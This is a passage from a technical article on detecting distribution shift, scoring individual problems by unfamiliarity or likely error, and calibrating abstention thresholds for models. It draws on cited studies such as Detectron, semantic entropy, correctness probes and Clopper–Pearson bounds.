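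A bigger worry is that the classifier will separate the two sets for a reason unrelated to difficulty. Hard problems might come from a research archive with typeset formulas, and easy ones from a school website in plain text. A difference in topic can be enough. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared machine-learning conference papers from different subject categories, their test detected the difference every time, with between 138 and 394 held-out papers. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that what people ask language models varies over time and between user groups and places. So a hard set collected a year later from other users would probably differ from the easy set even if it were no harder.

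The best protection is to draw both sets from the same source, over the same period. If that is impossible, the developer can convert everything to one format, remove headings and question numbers, and match each hard problem with an easy one of similar length, dropping those without a match. The result then applies only to the problems that remain. Two further checks are cheap:

- Train a classifier on length and format alone. If it reaches 57%, an accuracy of 58% from the full text is poor evidence of any other difference.
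- Compare easy problems from two different sources. The accuracy there shows how much a change of source can produce when difficulty stays the same.

Removing length automatically would be a mistake, though. In the addition example, the number of digits determines whether the two rules agree. A feature is a distraction if neither the correct rule nor the model's version of it could change with that feature. When that is unclear, it makes sense to run the test both with and without the feature.

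### Ranking single problems

Most classifiers output a probability as well as a label. Let $c(x)$ be the probability that problem $x$ came from the hard set. If the sets are equally large, Bayes' rule gives $c(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x))$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities (or densities) of $x$ under P and Q. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}.$$

If a classifier trained on equal numbers of hard and easy problems gives a probability p that a problem is from the hard set, then p/(1 − p) estimates the density ratio, which is how many times as likely the problem is under the hard distribution as under the easy one. An output of 0.9 means nine times as likely, 0.5 means equally likely and 0.2 means a quarter as likely. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) notes that if the sets differ in size, this expression must be multiplied by a known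 constant. The constant is the number of easy problems in the training half divided by the number of hard ones, so with three times as many easy problems, an output of 0.5 means three times as likely. Developers can use these ratios to reweight easy problems so that they stand in for hard ones, which is one way to set a threshold for abstaining.

Sorting the hard problems by $c(x)$ puts those most typical of the hard set first, and reading the top of the list is often the quickest way to find out what difference the classifier has detected. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets are supposed to be a random split. Its tests found a difference between the two sets, and many of the top-ranked images were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in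 the test set are more open and centred. A separate test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$. The difference did not reduce a digit classifier's accuracy.

The ranking does not show which problems lie outside the support of the easy distribution. For those problems the true ratio is infinite, but an estimate from a few hundred examples cannot distinguish a problem that never occurs in the easy distribution from one that occurs once in a million draws. A single very unusual problem in the hard set may even get a score near 0.5, because the classifier has learned nothing about problems like it. Rabanser and colleagues say that their method cannot decide whether a given input is out-of-distribution.

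### Testing the model's outputs

Much current practice goes back to the same paper and to black-box shift detection, an earlier method tested there. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates the idea with a model trained in August to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have it. In January the model diagnoses it in 5% of patients. Since the model is the same, the patients must have changed. This suggests comparing the two sets using the model's outputs, which are much simpler than the X-rays.

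Lipton and colleagues assumed label shift, in which diseases become more or less common but each one still looks the same on an X-ray. They also required the training data to include every disease and the model's average outputs for different diseases to be distinct enough (an invertible confusion matrix). They proved that under these conditions the mix of the model's diagnoses changes exactly when the mix of true diseases does. The theorem does not cover hard problems that involve covariate shift, where only the questions change, as they usually do.

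In the addition example, a model that adds only the last four digits of each number produces the same distribution of answers for random five-digit numbers as for numbers up to 9,999. A test on its outputs would find no difference between the two sets, although the model gets every five-digit sum wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless found that testing outputs worked well on ordinary image shifts. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and the removal of one class. They compared several ways to represent the images, such as raw pixels and compressed versions. The best overall was the list of probabilities that the model gave to the ten classes, with a separate test for each class and a correction for running several tests. These are the average detection rates at a 5% significance level:

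| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 65% | 79% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 42% | 67% |

The averages mix very different cases. The output test detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but only 14% of small shifts with 100. With 100 images, it also detected only 25% of the shifts that changed a tenth of the images. A hard set in which most problems are ordinary and a few are strange would be similarly difficult to detect.

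Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the model trained on photographs of objects from one side (0° to 175°) and was tested on photographs from the other (180° to 355°). The shift tests detected the change, but the model's accuracy did not fall. To identify harmful shifts, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the inputs most typical of the new set and checking the model's answers against those labels. This required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the inputs. However, even a few labels may be impossible to get for problems that nobody can answer reliably.

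### Detectron: looking for harmful shift

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, tried to detect harmful shifts without labels. Their method, Detectron, adapts Rejectron, an earlier algorithm that decides which individual inputs to reject. Detectron tests whether a second model could do as well as the first on the training data and still give different answers on the new set. If it could, the training data do not determine the answers there.

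Suppose the deployed model in the addition example follows rule A, ordinary addition. A second model could switch to rule B, which keeps only the last four digits, and change its answers to the five-digit sums without losing any accuracy on the short ones. To change its answers to new short sums, it would have to memorize exceptions, which would probably lower its accuracy on other short sums.

Detectron starts with a copy $g$ of the deployed model $f$ and trains it further on two sets at once. On the labelled training data it uses the ordinary loss, which rewards correct answers. On each new problem $x$ it uses a disagreement loss,

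$$-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log g_c(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of possible answers and $g_c(x)$ is the probability that the copy gives to answer $c$. The loss is lowest when the copy spreads its probability evenly over every answer except the deployed model's.

The disagreement loss has a weight of 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of new problems. With 50 new problems the weight is 1/51, so disagreeing on all 50 counts for less than getting one more training example right. Training also stops if accuracy on held-out easy data falls by more than five percentage points. Detectron then removes the problems on which the copy disagrees and trains another copy on the rest, up to five copies in all. The disagreement rate is the share of new problems on which at least one copy disagrees with the deployed model.

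A large neural network can eventually learn to disagree on anything, so the disagreement rate means little without a comparison. Detectron runs the same procedure 100 times on fresh samples from the easy distribution, each as large as the new set. It reports a harmful shift if the rate on the new set is higher than in 95 of those runs. A second version compares entropy, which measures the spread of the combined predictions of the model and its copies.

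Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts known to lower performance. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, on which the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. Camelyon17 has images of lymph-node tissue, and accuracy fell from 93% to 81% when they came from a different hospital. In the third, a model that predicts heart disease from patient records went from an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.70 on patients from other places. The table gives the share of 100 random samples in which each test detected the shift, at a 5% false-alarm rate:

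| Data | Test | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron (entropy) | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| | Model's outputs | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| | Classifier test | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Camelyon17 | Detectron (entropy) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Model's outputs | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| | Classifier test | 11% | 59% | 59% |
| Heart disease | Detectron (entropy) | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Model's outputs | 13% | 22% | 46% |
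| | Classifier test | 15% | 51% | 98% |

Detectron's advantage is largest in small samples, partly because it can use every new case, whereas the classifier test needs half of them for training. On CIFAR-10.1, the classifier test's detection rate was no higher than its false-alarm rate even with 50 photographs, although the model's accuracy had dropped by ten points. The test's failure to detect a difference was therefore not good evidence that the two sets were alike.

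Detectron can call a shift "harmful" even when the deployed model is right, because it looks for models that do well on the easy data and disagree more often on the new set. If the deployed model follows rule A, all its answers to the five-digit sums are correct, but the existence of rule B could still trigger the alarm. Detectron can also miss errors. If the type of model is too simple to represent the true rule, every version that fits the training data may agree on the same wrong answers, and Detectron will find nothing.

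Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the disagreement loss also has a flaw when there are more than two possible answers. With five answers, the loss favors the four alternatives equally, so the deployed model's answer can remain the most probable even where disagreeing would be better. Their replacement only lowers the probability of the deployed model's answer and doesn't constrain how the rest is divided among the others. On the heart-disease data, which has five levels of severity, it raised the AUROC for distinguishing shifted and unshifted samples from 0.82 to 0.91 with ten patients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 with twenty.

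All three of Detectron's main benchmarks involve shifts that lowered performance, so they don't test whether it avoids raising an alarm when a shift is harmless. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a successor called D3M. D3M learns a range of plausible final layers for the network in advance instead of retraining copies, so it needs no training data once the model is in use. It measures how often samples from that range disagree with the average prediction. In hospital records, a model that predicted deaths within 14 days performed almost equally well from one half-year to the next, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When the researchers trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures of other age groups, performance fell and D3M detected the shift.

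D3M's detection rates on the three earlier benchmarks were broadly similar to Detectron's but varied much more between runs. With 20 heart-disease patients, its average detection rate was 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The comparison also favours D3M because its false-alarm rate was 10%, while the Detectron figures match those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at a 5% rate. Neither method applies directly to free-form answers such as proofs, because both count disagreements between choices from a fixed list.

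## Scoring single problems by unfamiliarity and by likely error

Even when a test shows that the hard problems differ from the easy ones, the developer still needs a score for each hard problem to decide whether the model should answer it. Unfamiliarity scores measure how much a problem differs from the training data, which is the aim of out-of-distribution detection. Likely-error scores estimate the probability that the model's answer is wrong.

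Imagine a model trained on school mathematics that receives two new problems:

- The fraction puzzle: find positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that $\frac{a}{b+c} + \frac{b}{a+c} + \frac{c}{a+b} = 4$. This looks like a school exercise, but the numbers in the smallest solution have about 80 digits. A tempting wrong answer is 11, 4 and −1, which satisfies the equation but includes a negative number.
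- The geese question: "A knight hath seven geese and a fox taketh two. How many hath he yet?" The wording is strange, but the answer is simply five.

Suppose the model gets the puzzle wrong and the geese question right. The overseer then wants a score that flags the puzzle and lets the geese question through. The available scores differ in what they need and what they cost:

| Score | What it needs | Extra cost per problem |
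|---|---|---|
| Distance to training examples | Internal activations and stored features of the training data | A quick lookup |
| Estimated density | A generative model of the easy problems | One run of that model |
| Energy | The model's raw outputs | Almost nothing |
| Top output probability | Output probabilities | Almost nothing |
| Disagreement among models | Several separately trained models | One run of each model |
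| Agreement among samples | Permission to ask repeatedly | About ten more answers, plus a comparison of their meanings |
| Stated confidence | Text access only | One short extra query |
| Correctness probe | Internal activations and several hundred answers marked right or wrong | Almost nothing |

### Unfamiliarity scores

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal features. Distance scores compare the features $z$ of a new problem with those of the training data. The best-known version, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the average features $\mu_c$ of each class of training example and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary:

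$$D(x) = \min_c\,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c).$$

A gap counts for more in a direction where the training features vary little. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a gap of 3 adds 9 to the score for the first and 0.09 for the second. A simpler version uses the distance to the nearest few training examples. According to *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), distance scores had been the best choice for summarization and translation, but peculiarities of both the questions and the answers make them unsuitable for mathematical reasoning.

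Density scores estimate how probable the problem is under the easy distribution. A language model trained on easy problems gives a probability to any text, so it can supply the estimate. Energy scores use the raw outputs $l_i$ that a classifier computes for its options before converting them to probabilities:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{l_i}.$$

Lower energy suggests a more familiar input. Raw outputs of 5 and 0 give an energy of about −5, and raw outputs of 10 and 5 give about −10, although the top probability is 99.3% in both cases. The energy therefore reflects the overall size of the outputs, which is lost when they are converted to probabilities.

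All three scores would probably misjudge both example problems. The geese question is far from ordinary school text, while the fraction puzzle is close to other short equations. A theorem by Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, helps explain why. Suppose an input has two independent parts, and a network can do its training task using only one of them. If the network compresses its input as far as the task allows, its features contain no information about the other part, so no distance between features can detect a change in it. In one of their examples, a network trained on unlabeled photographs of faces made little use of eyebrows and mouths, so it could not detect new facial expressions.

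This failure can go unnoticed on common benchmarks because their familiar and unfamiliar images come from different collections and differ in many ways at once. Yang, Yu and Desell propose splitting a single collection instead, treating randomly chosen labels as familiar and the rest as new. Their theorem is about new labels, but similar reasoning applies to difficulty. If features capture a problem's topic and format but nothing that makes it hard, they cannot distinguish the fraction puzzle from a routine equation.

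### Likely-error scores

The likely-error score that takes the least computation is the probability the model gives its own answer. For free text, developers often average the log-probabilities of the words. This score can change with wording that has nothing to do with the answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) used physics problems written in four versions each, changing only a detail that a computer algebra system had shown to be irrelevant. One problem is to find the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second, and its text also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave that answer fell by almost two thirds when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

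For half of the 140 problems tested, at least one such change cut the probability of the right answer by about 40% or more. The share was 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect was largest when an irrelevant number nearly matched the correct answer. A threshold on output probability could therefore flag the geese question because of the knight and the fox, even though the model can subtract two from seven.

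Measuring disagreement within an ensemble, a set of separately trained models, is meant to distinguish uncertainty caused by gaps in what the models learned from uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question. If one model gives "yes" 95% and another gives "no" 95%, their average is 50–50, which has an entropy, or uncertainty, of 1 bit. Each model alone has only 0.29 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.71. If both models give 50–50, the total is again 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement, and the question may be ambiguous. However, models with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, which disagreement can't reveal. If every model in an ensemble learned to keep only the last four digits of each number, they would all give the same wrong answer to a five-digit sum. Adding more easy training data can make this worse. Li and colleagues showed that as training data grow,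 the plausible versions of a classifier converge, so the uncertainty that comes from disagreement shrinks even for unfamiliar inputs. Detectron avoids this by training its copies to disagree.

With a language model, a developer can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is

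$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90,$$

and if all ten agree it is zero. On the fraction puzzle, the answers might scatter, which would raise the alarm. But if all ten are 11, 4 and −1, the entropy is zero and the wrong answer goes through. On the geese question, ten answers of "five" would outweigh any effect of the odd wording on the word probabilities, which is a real advantage.

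Asking the model how confident it is needs no access to its internals. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed four language models their own answers and asked them to rate their confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the output probabilities did. But the ratings correlated only loosely with those probabilities, at about 0.3 to 0.4, so they may still add information.

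A correctness probe predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. The developer runs the model on problems with known answers, marks the model's answers, and usually fits a logistic regression to the activations at the end of the prompt. The probe can then estimate the probability of a correct answer before the model writes anything. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on mathematics and programming problems and compared them with simple classifiers given only the question's length or its words. For a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the word classifier and 0.61 for the length classifier. For a small programming model, the gap was much narrower, with 0.91 for the probe and 0.86 for the word classifier.

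These probes got worse as models reasoned for longer. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% at the lowest reasoning setting to 92.0% at the highest, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at the highest setting but only 0.67 at the middle one. Perhaps the result of a long chain of reasoning depends too much on steps the model has not taken yet. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also notes that earlier probes worked better on trivia than on mathematics. One remedy is to read the activations later. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe read the first 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer. Among answers that had not yet stated a result, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. Only 45 of those 412 answers were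 wrong, so the figure is imprecise.

The labels for a probe should come from the model's own results. On 4,000 competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted difficulty for students much more accurately than they predicted the model's success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, the probes trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the student ratings did. Neither kind of label ensures that a probe will flag the fraction puzzle. If the model did well on short equations in the labelled set, the probe may have learned to predict success on short equations.

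### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues think the standard approach to out-of-distribution detection is fundamentally mistaken, because its scores don't measure whether an input comes from another distribution. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. Distance scores measure whether the input's features are unusual to that classifier, and output scores, including energy, mostly measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label applies.

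Researchers trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs lay almost on top of those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. To find a limit on how well a better distance could do, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even this classifier made errors on the harder image sets, and its error was still more than 5% with the features of a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. Picking out the most useful features for one unfamiliar set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over ten points on average, but the same choice could lower it on other sets.

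Output scores did badly too. Thresholds that passed 95% of familiar images also passed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 image models. The scores barely distinguished familiar photographs of several objects from unfamiliar images, because the models were unsure which object to name. The results were even worse for a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset, but its output scores passed over 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

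A better density estimate does not necessarily help. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar ones have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Scoring numbers by their true density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious. Scoring them by a badly wrong density, centred far to the left, gives 0.92, because it ranks larger numbers as more suspicious. The score should track the density ratio between the two distributions. A developer can estimate that ratio with the classifier from the two-sample test, but this requires a sample of the hard problems, which is not available to someone who does not know what kind of unfamiliar problem to expect.

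An overseer may not care which distribution a problem came from, as long as the score predicts errors. *TrustLoRA* (2025) applies this aim to images altered by bad weather or faulty cameras, where the system should reject the images it gets wrong and accept those it gets right. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) cites Jaeger and colleagues' argument that researchers should compare all such scores on a common benchmark that accounts for the classifier's own performance. If scores are judged by how well they predict errors, some of the failures in the critique no longer count as failures. A photograph of several objects may be worth flagging if the model often names the wrong one. Flagging the geese question is a mistake, even though the question comes from outside the training distribution.

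*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) found that out-of-distribution methods, which score how unfamiliar an input is, are poorly suited to detecting errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies with the same result.

It does not answer the other half of the critique of likely-error scores, though. When a network confidently labels a dog as a cat, the input is unfamiliar and the label is wrong, so the score misses it whether the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs or errors. The argument from the two addition rules also applies to scores. A score computed from the model and the easy data is the same whichever rule is true, so it cannot track error outside the support under both rules. It can work only if the hard problems resemble the easy ones in the right way.

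### Scores designed to track error

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, worked out what a score should measure if its purpose is to catch errors. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests, implies that the best score is the ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$. For any given rate of false flags, declining the inputs with the lowest ratios lets through the fewest errors. By Bayes' rule,

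$$\frac{\Pr[\text{right} \mid x]}{\Pr[\text{wrong} \mid x]} = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \cdot \frac{\Pr[\text{right}]}{\Pr[\text{wrong}]},$$

so ranking by this ratio is the same as ranking by the probability of being right, as Chow's rule does. The top output probability gives the same ranking if it equals the true chance of being right. The margin, which is the gap between the two largest raw outputs, also does so if almost all of the remaining probability is on the second option.

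They then changed the distance scores. Instead of measuring the distance to all training examples, their neighbour score compares distances to examples that the classifier got right and to examples that it got wrong:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(\log v_i - \log u_i\bigr),$$

where $u_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest right example and $v_i$ the distance to the $i$-th nearest wrong one. Values of $k$ from 25 to 50 worked well. If the right examples are all at distance 2 and the wrong ones at distance 6, the score is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. It is also 1.1 if the distances are 20 and 60, so being far from everything no longer lowers the score. That could let the geese question through, provided it is closer to questions the model gets right. But it could also let through a remote problem for which neither group of examples is any guide.

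Heng and Soh tested the scores on two strong image classifiers, CLIP and EVA, and on a small language model that rates product reviews. They used labelled examples from the ordinary training data. For the images, the test sets mixed ordinary photographs with shifted versions such as sketches and corrupted pictures. The table gives the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, in percent, so lower is better:

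| Score | CLIP | EVA | Shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 21.5 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Distance to class averages | 11.3 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| Distance to neighbours | 9.8 | 5.6 | 21.3 |
| Top output probability | 8.4 | 5.4 | 13.9 |
| Margin | 5.7 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| Right and wrong neighbours | 5.9 | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| Right and wrong neighbours, plus margin | 5.0 | 4.0 | 13.8 |

This average has the flaws of any area under a risk-coverage curve, but within each column every score ranks the same classifier's answers, so the differences come from the ranking. Separating right neighbours from wrong ones cut the average for CLIP by 40%, using the same features. This supports the overseer's reply to Li and colleagues, because the distances became much more useful once they measured likely error. Still, the plain margin, which uses no labelled examples, did slightly better than the new neighbour score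 in all three columns. Combining the two gave a modest further gain, which almost disappeared on ordinary ImageNet photographs when only one labelled image in a thousand was available (4.81 compared with 4.83 for the margin alone).

The result is about shifts in style on tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. The language model in the test only chose a rating, and Heng and Soh leave text-generating models to future work. Their proof of optimality also requires the true densities of right and wrong answers, but estimates of them fitted on easy problems may be wrong for hard ones.

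For text-generating models, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, combined output entropy with a correctness probe. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, one of trivia and two of medicine and biology, and gave them to four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one main answer, which another language model marked, and ten more varied answers for computing semantic entropy. They trained the probe on 70% of the questions, and then fitted a logistic regression that turned the entropy and the probe's output into a single score. The AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on the trivia questions were:

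| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The combination helped Qwen because many of its answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy, meaning that all ten samples agreed, as with 11, 4 and −1. The probe often still gave the wrong answers higher risk scores. With Ministral on the biology questions, setting a threshold on entropy could not bring the error rate below 15% unless the model declined nearly every question. Adding the probe brought the error rate lower.

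But adding the probe raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in only five of the 12 pairs of model and dataset. It improved the score from average word probabilities, which takes much less compute, in ten. Each test set had about 150 questions, so small differences mean little. Every score was weaker on average on the hardest dataset, a set of medical questions of which the models got only 17% to 23% right, than on the other two.

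### Whether models use their own confidence

Language models can also choose to abstain without a developer applying these scores. To study what drives this choice, Kumaran and colleagues gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability the models assigned to their chosen answers. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. The probability recorded earlier predicted its abstentions much better than the question's difficulty did. When that probability was about 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain.

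To test whether confidence causes abstention, they intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They picked 50 questions that it had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed 500 new questions. The model normally abstained on 28% of these. At full strength, pushing towards high confidence lowered the rate to 7%, and pushing towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

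This is good evidence that a signal inside the model controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the signal is confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction they added partly represents the decision to abstain.

A model can act on its confidence and still choose poorly which questions to answer. Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. GPT-4o's output probabilities did much better, with an AUROC of 0.90, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1% when it declined more than half of the questions. If that AUROC held for these questions, answering the same number, but picking those with the highest output probabilities, would have given an accuracy of at least 81%. Any lower accuracy would mean that too many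 wrong answers ranked above right ones for an AUROC of 0.90.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a similar gap between what can be read from a model's internals and what the model does. They gave ten models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and compared the raw output for the most likely opening of an answer with that for the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "I don't know". This comparison separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the answer opening still had the higher raw output on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

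They switched components of the networks on and off and found that the decision to answer or abstain depended on typically about 5% of them. Some early components made answering more likely, and later ones counteracted this too weakly. A small classifier trained on the activations of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own comparison did. However, the unanswerable questions were unanswerable because, for example, a document needed to answer them had been removed. The fraction puzzle has an answer and includes all the information needed to find it, so these signals may not respond to it.

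### Choosing a score

Both studies suggest that a developer should set a threshold on an external score instead of leaving the decision to the model. Which score to use depends mainly on access and on how many marked answers are available:

- With text access only, compare repeated samples. Semantic entropy had the best average AUROC of any single score on all three of Phillips and colleagues' datasets, and it is less sensitive to odd wording than a single probability. Stated confidence is a cheaper substitute when ten extra answers cost too much.
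- With output probabilities and a fixed list of answers, start with the margin, which costs almost nothing and did well under covariate shift. Add right and wrong neighbours if there are plenty of marked examples.
- With internal access and several hundred marked answers, train a probe and try it with and without semantic entropy, since the best choice varied from model to model. Compare it with a classifier that uses only the words of the question. If the two do equally well, the probe may have learned little more than which topics are easy.
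- For models that reason at length, prefer repeated samples or a probe that reads part of the reasoning, because probes on the prompt alone lose accuracy.

Unfamiliarity scores are most useful as a check on these. A probe's output means little for a problem unlike any that it was fitted on, and a large distance is a warning of that. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, built this check into a classifier's output probabilities. The probability of option $i$ is proportional to

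$$(2+q)^{\,d\,l_i},$$

where $l_i$ is the raw output. To find $q$, one goes through the training examples from nearest to farthest and counts how many the model classified correctly, with the same label it now predicts, before the first exception. The factor $d$ falls from 1 to 0 as the nearest example gets farther away. With raw outputs of 2 and 0, $q = 8$ and $d = 0.9$, the top probability is 98%. With no matching neighbours it drops to 78%, and if the problem is farther away than any labelled example it is 50%, however large the raw outputs are.

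A check like this would probably flag the geese question, so it suits a hospital with a specialist available better than a service where each false flag loses a useful answer. It would not flag the fraction puzzle if the puzzle's features lie among those of equations the model solves. All of these scores can fail together when a model makes the same confident mistake every time on a familiar-looking problem. An independent check of the answer, where one exists, is more useful than another score. For the puzzle, substituting 11, 4 and −1 and looking at the signs takes a few seconds.

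## Setting the threshold when only easy answers can be checked

A score ranks problems by how likely the model is to get them right, but the developer still has to choose a cut-off below which the model abstains. For easy problems, there is a standard method that comes with a guarantee. It needs a calibration set, a random sample of easy problems not used to train the model or the score.

1. Run the model on the calibration set, mark each answer right or wrong, and record its score.
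2. Pick a cut-off and keep the answers whose scores clear it.
3. Count the errors among these accepted answers.
4. From that count, work out an upper bound on the true error rate.
5. Use the cut-off if the bound is no higher than the target.

Suppose the model has 300 accepted answers and all of them are right. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a model that errs occasionally can get 300 answers right by luck. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of that is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

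$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If 300 answers contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. For $n$ answers without an error, the bound is approximately $3/n$. With three errors among the 300, the observed rate is 1% and the bound is 2.6%. The 1% and 2.6% figures are Clopper–Pearson bounds (1934), which use exact binomial probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality has a simpler formula but gives a bound of 7.1% for 300 error-free answers.

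The 95% is the probability of drawing a calibration sample that produces a cut-off meeting the target. About one in twenty developers who follow the procedure may therefore get a cut-off that misses the target without knowing it.

A weaker promise needs fewer labels. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, used conformal risk control, which limits the share of all problems that get a wrong answer. If the model would answer $k$ of $n$ calibration problems wrongly at some cut-off, the cut-off passes when

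$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \leq \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. This keeps the error rate below the target on average over possible calibration sets, but gives no confidence level for the one set the developer has. Gu and colleagues applied it to a model that reasons through each problem several times and takes a weighted vote. On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, the accuracy of the answers given was 90.1%, with abstentions on fewer than 5% of problems. A plain majority vote was right 82.3% of the time and the weighted vote without abstention 87.4%, so most of the improvement came from the weighting.

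### Trying many cut-offs

In practice a developer tries many cut-offs and keeps the loosest one that passes. This weakens the 95% bound, because each cut-off has up to a 5% chance of passing when it should fail. If 20 cut-offs each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would pass wrongly 64% of the time. Real cut-offs accept mostly the same answers, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

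The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of cut-offs. With 20 cut-offs, each gets 0.25%, and the bound for 300 clean answers rises from 1.0% to 2.0%.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this drawback by testing the cut-offs in order, from strictest to loosest. It accepts a cut-off only if the bound meets the target there and at every stricter cut-off. The method can therefore accept a cut-off whose true error rate is too high only if the first such cut-off in the order wrongly passes. The probability of that is at most 5%, and testing the other cut-offs doesn't increase it.

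The search has to start at a cut-off that accepts enough answers. With only five accepted, the bound on the error rate is 45% even if all five are right, so the search would stop at once. For a 10% target, the starting cut-off has to accept at least 29 answers. The developer should choose that cut-off, and the rest of the list, before looking at the marks.

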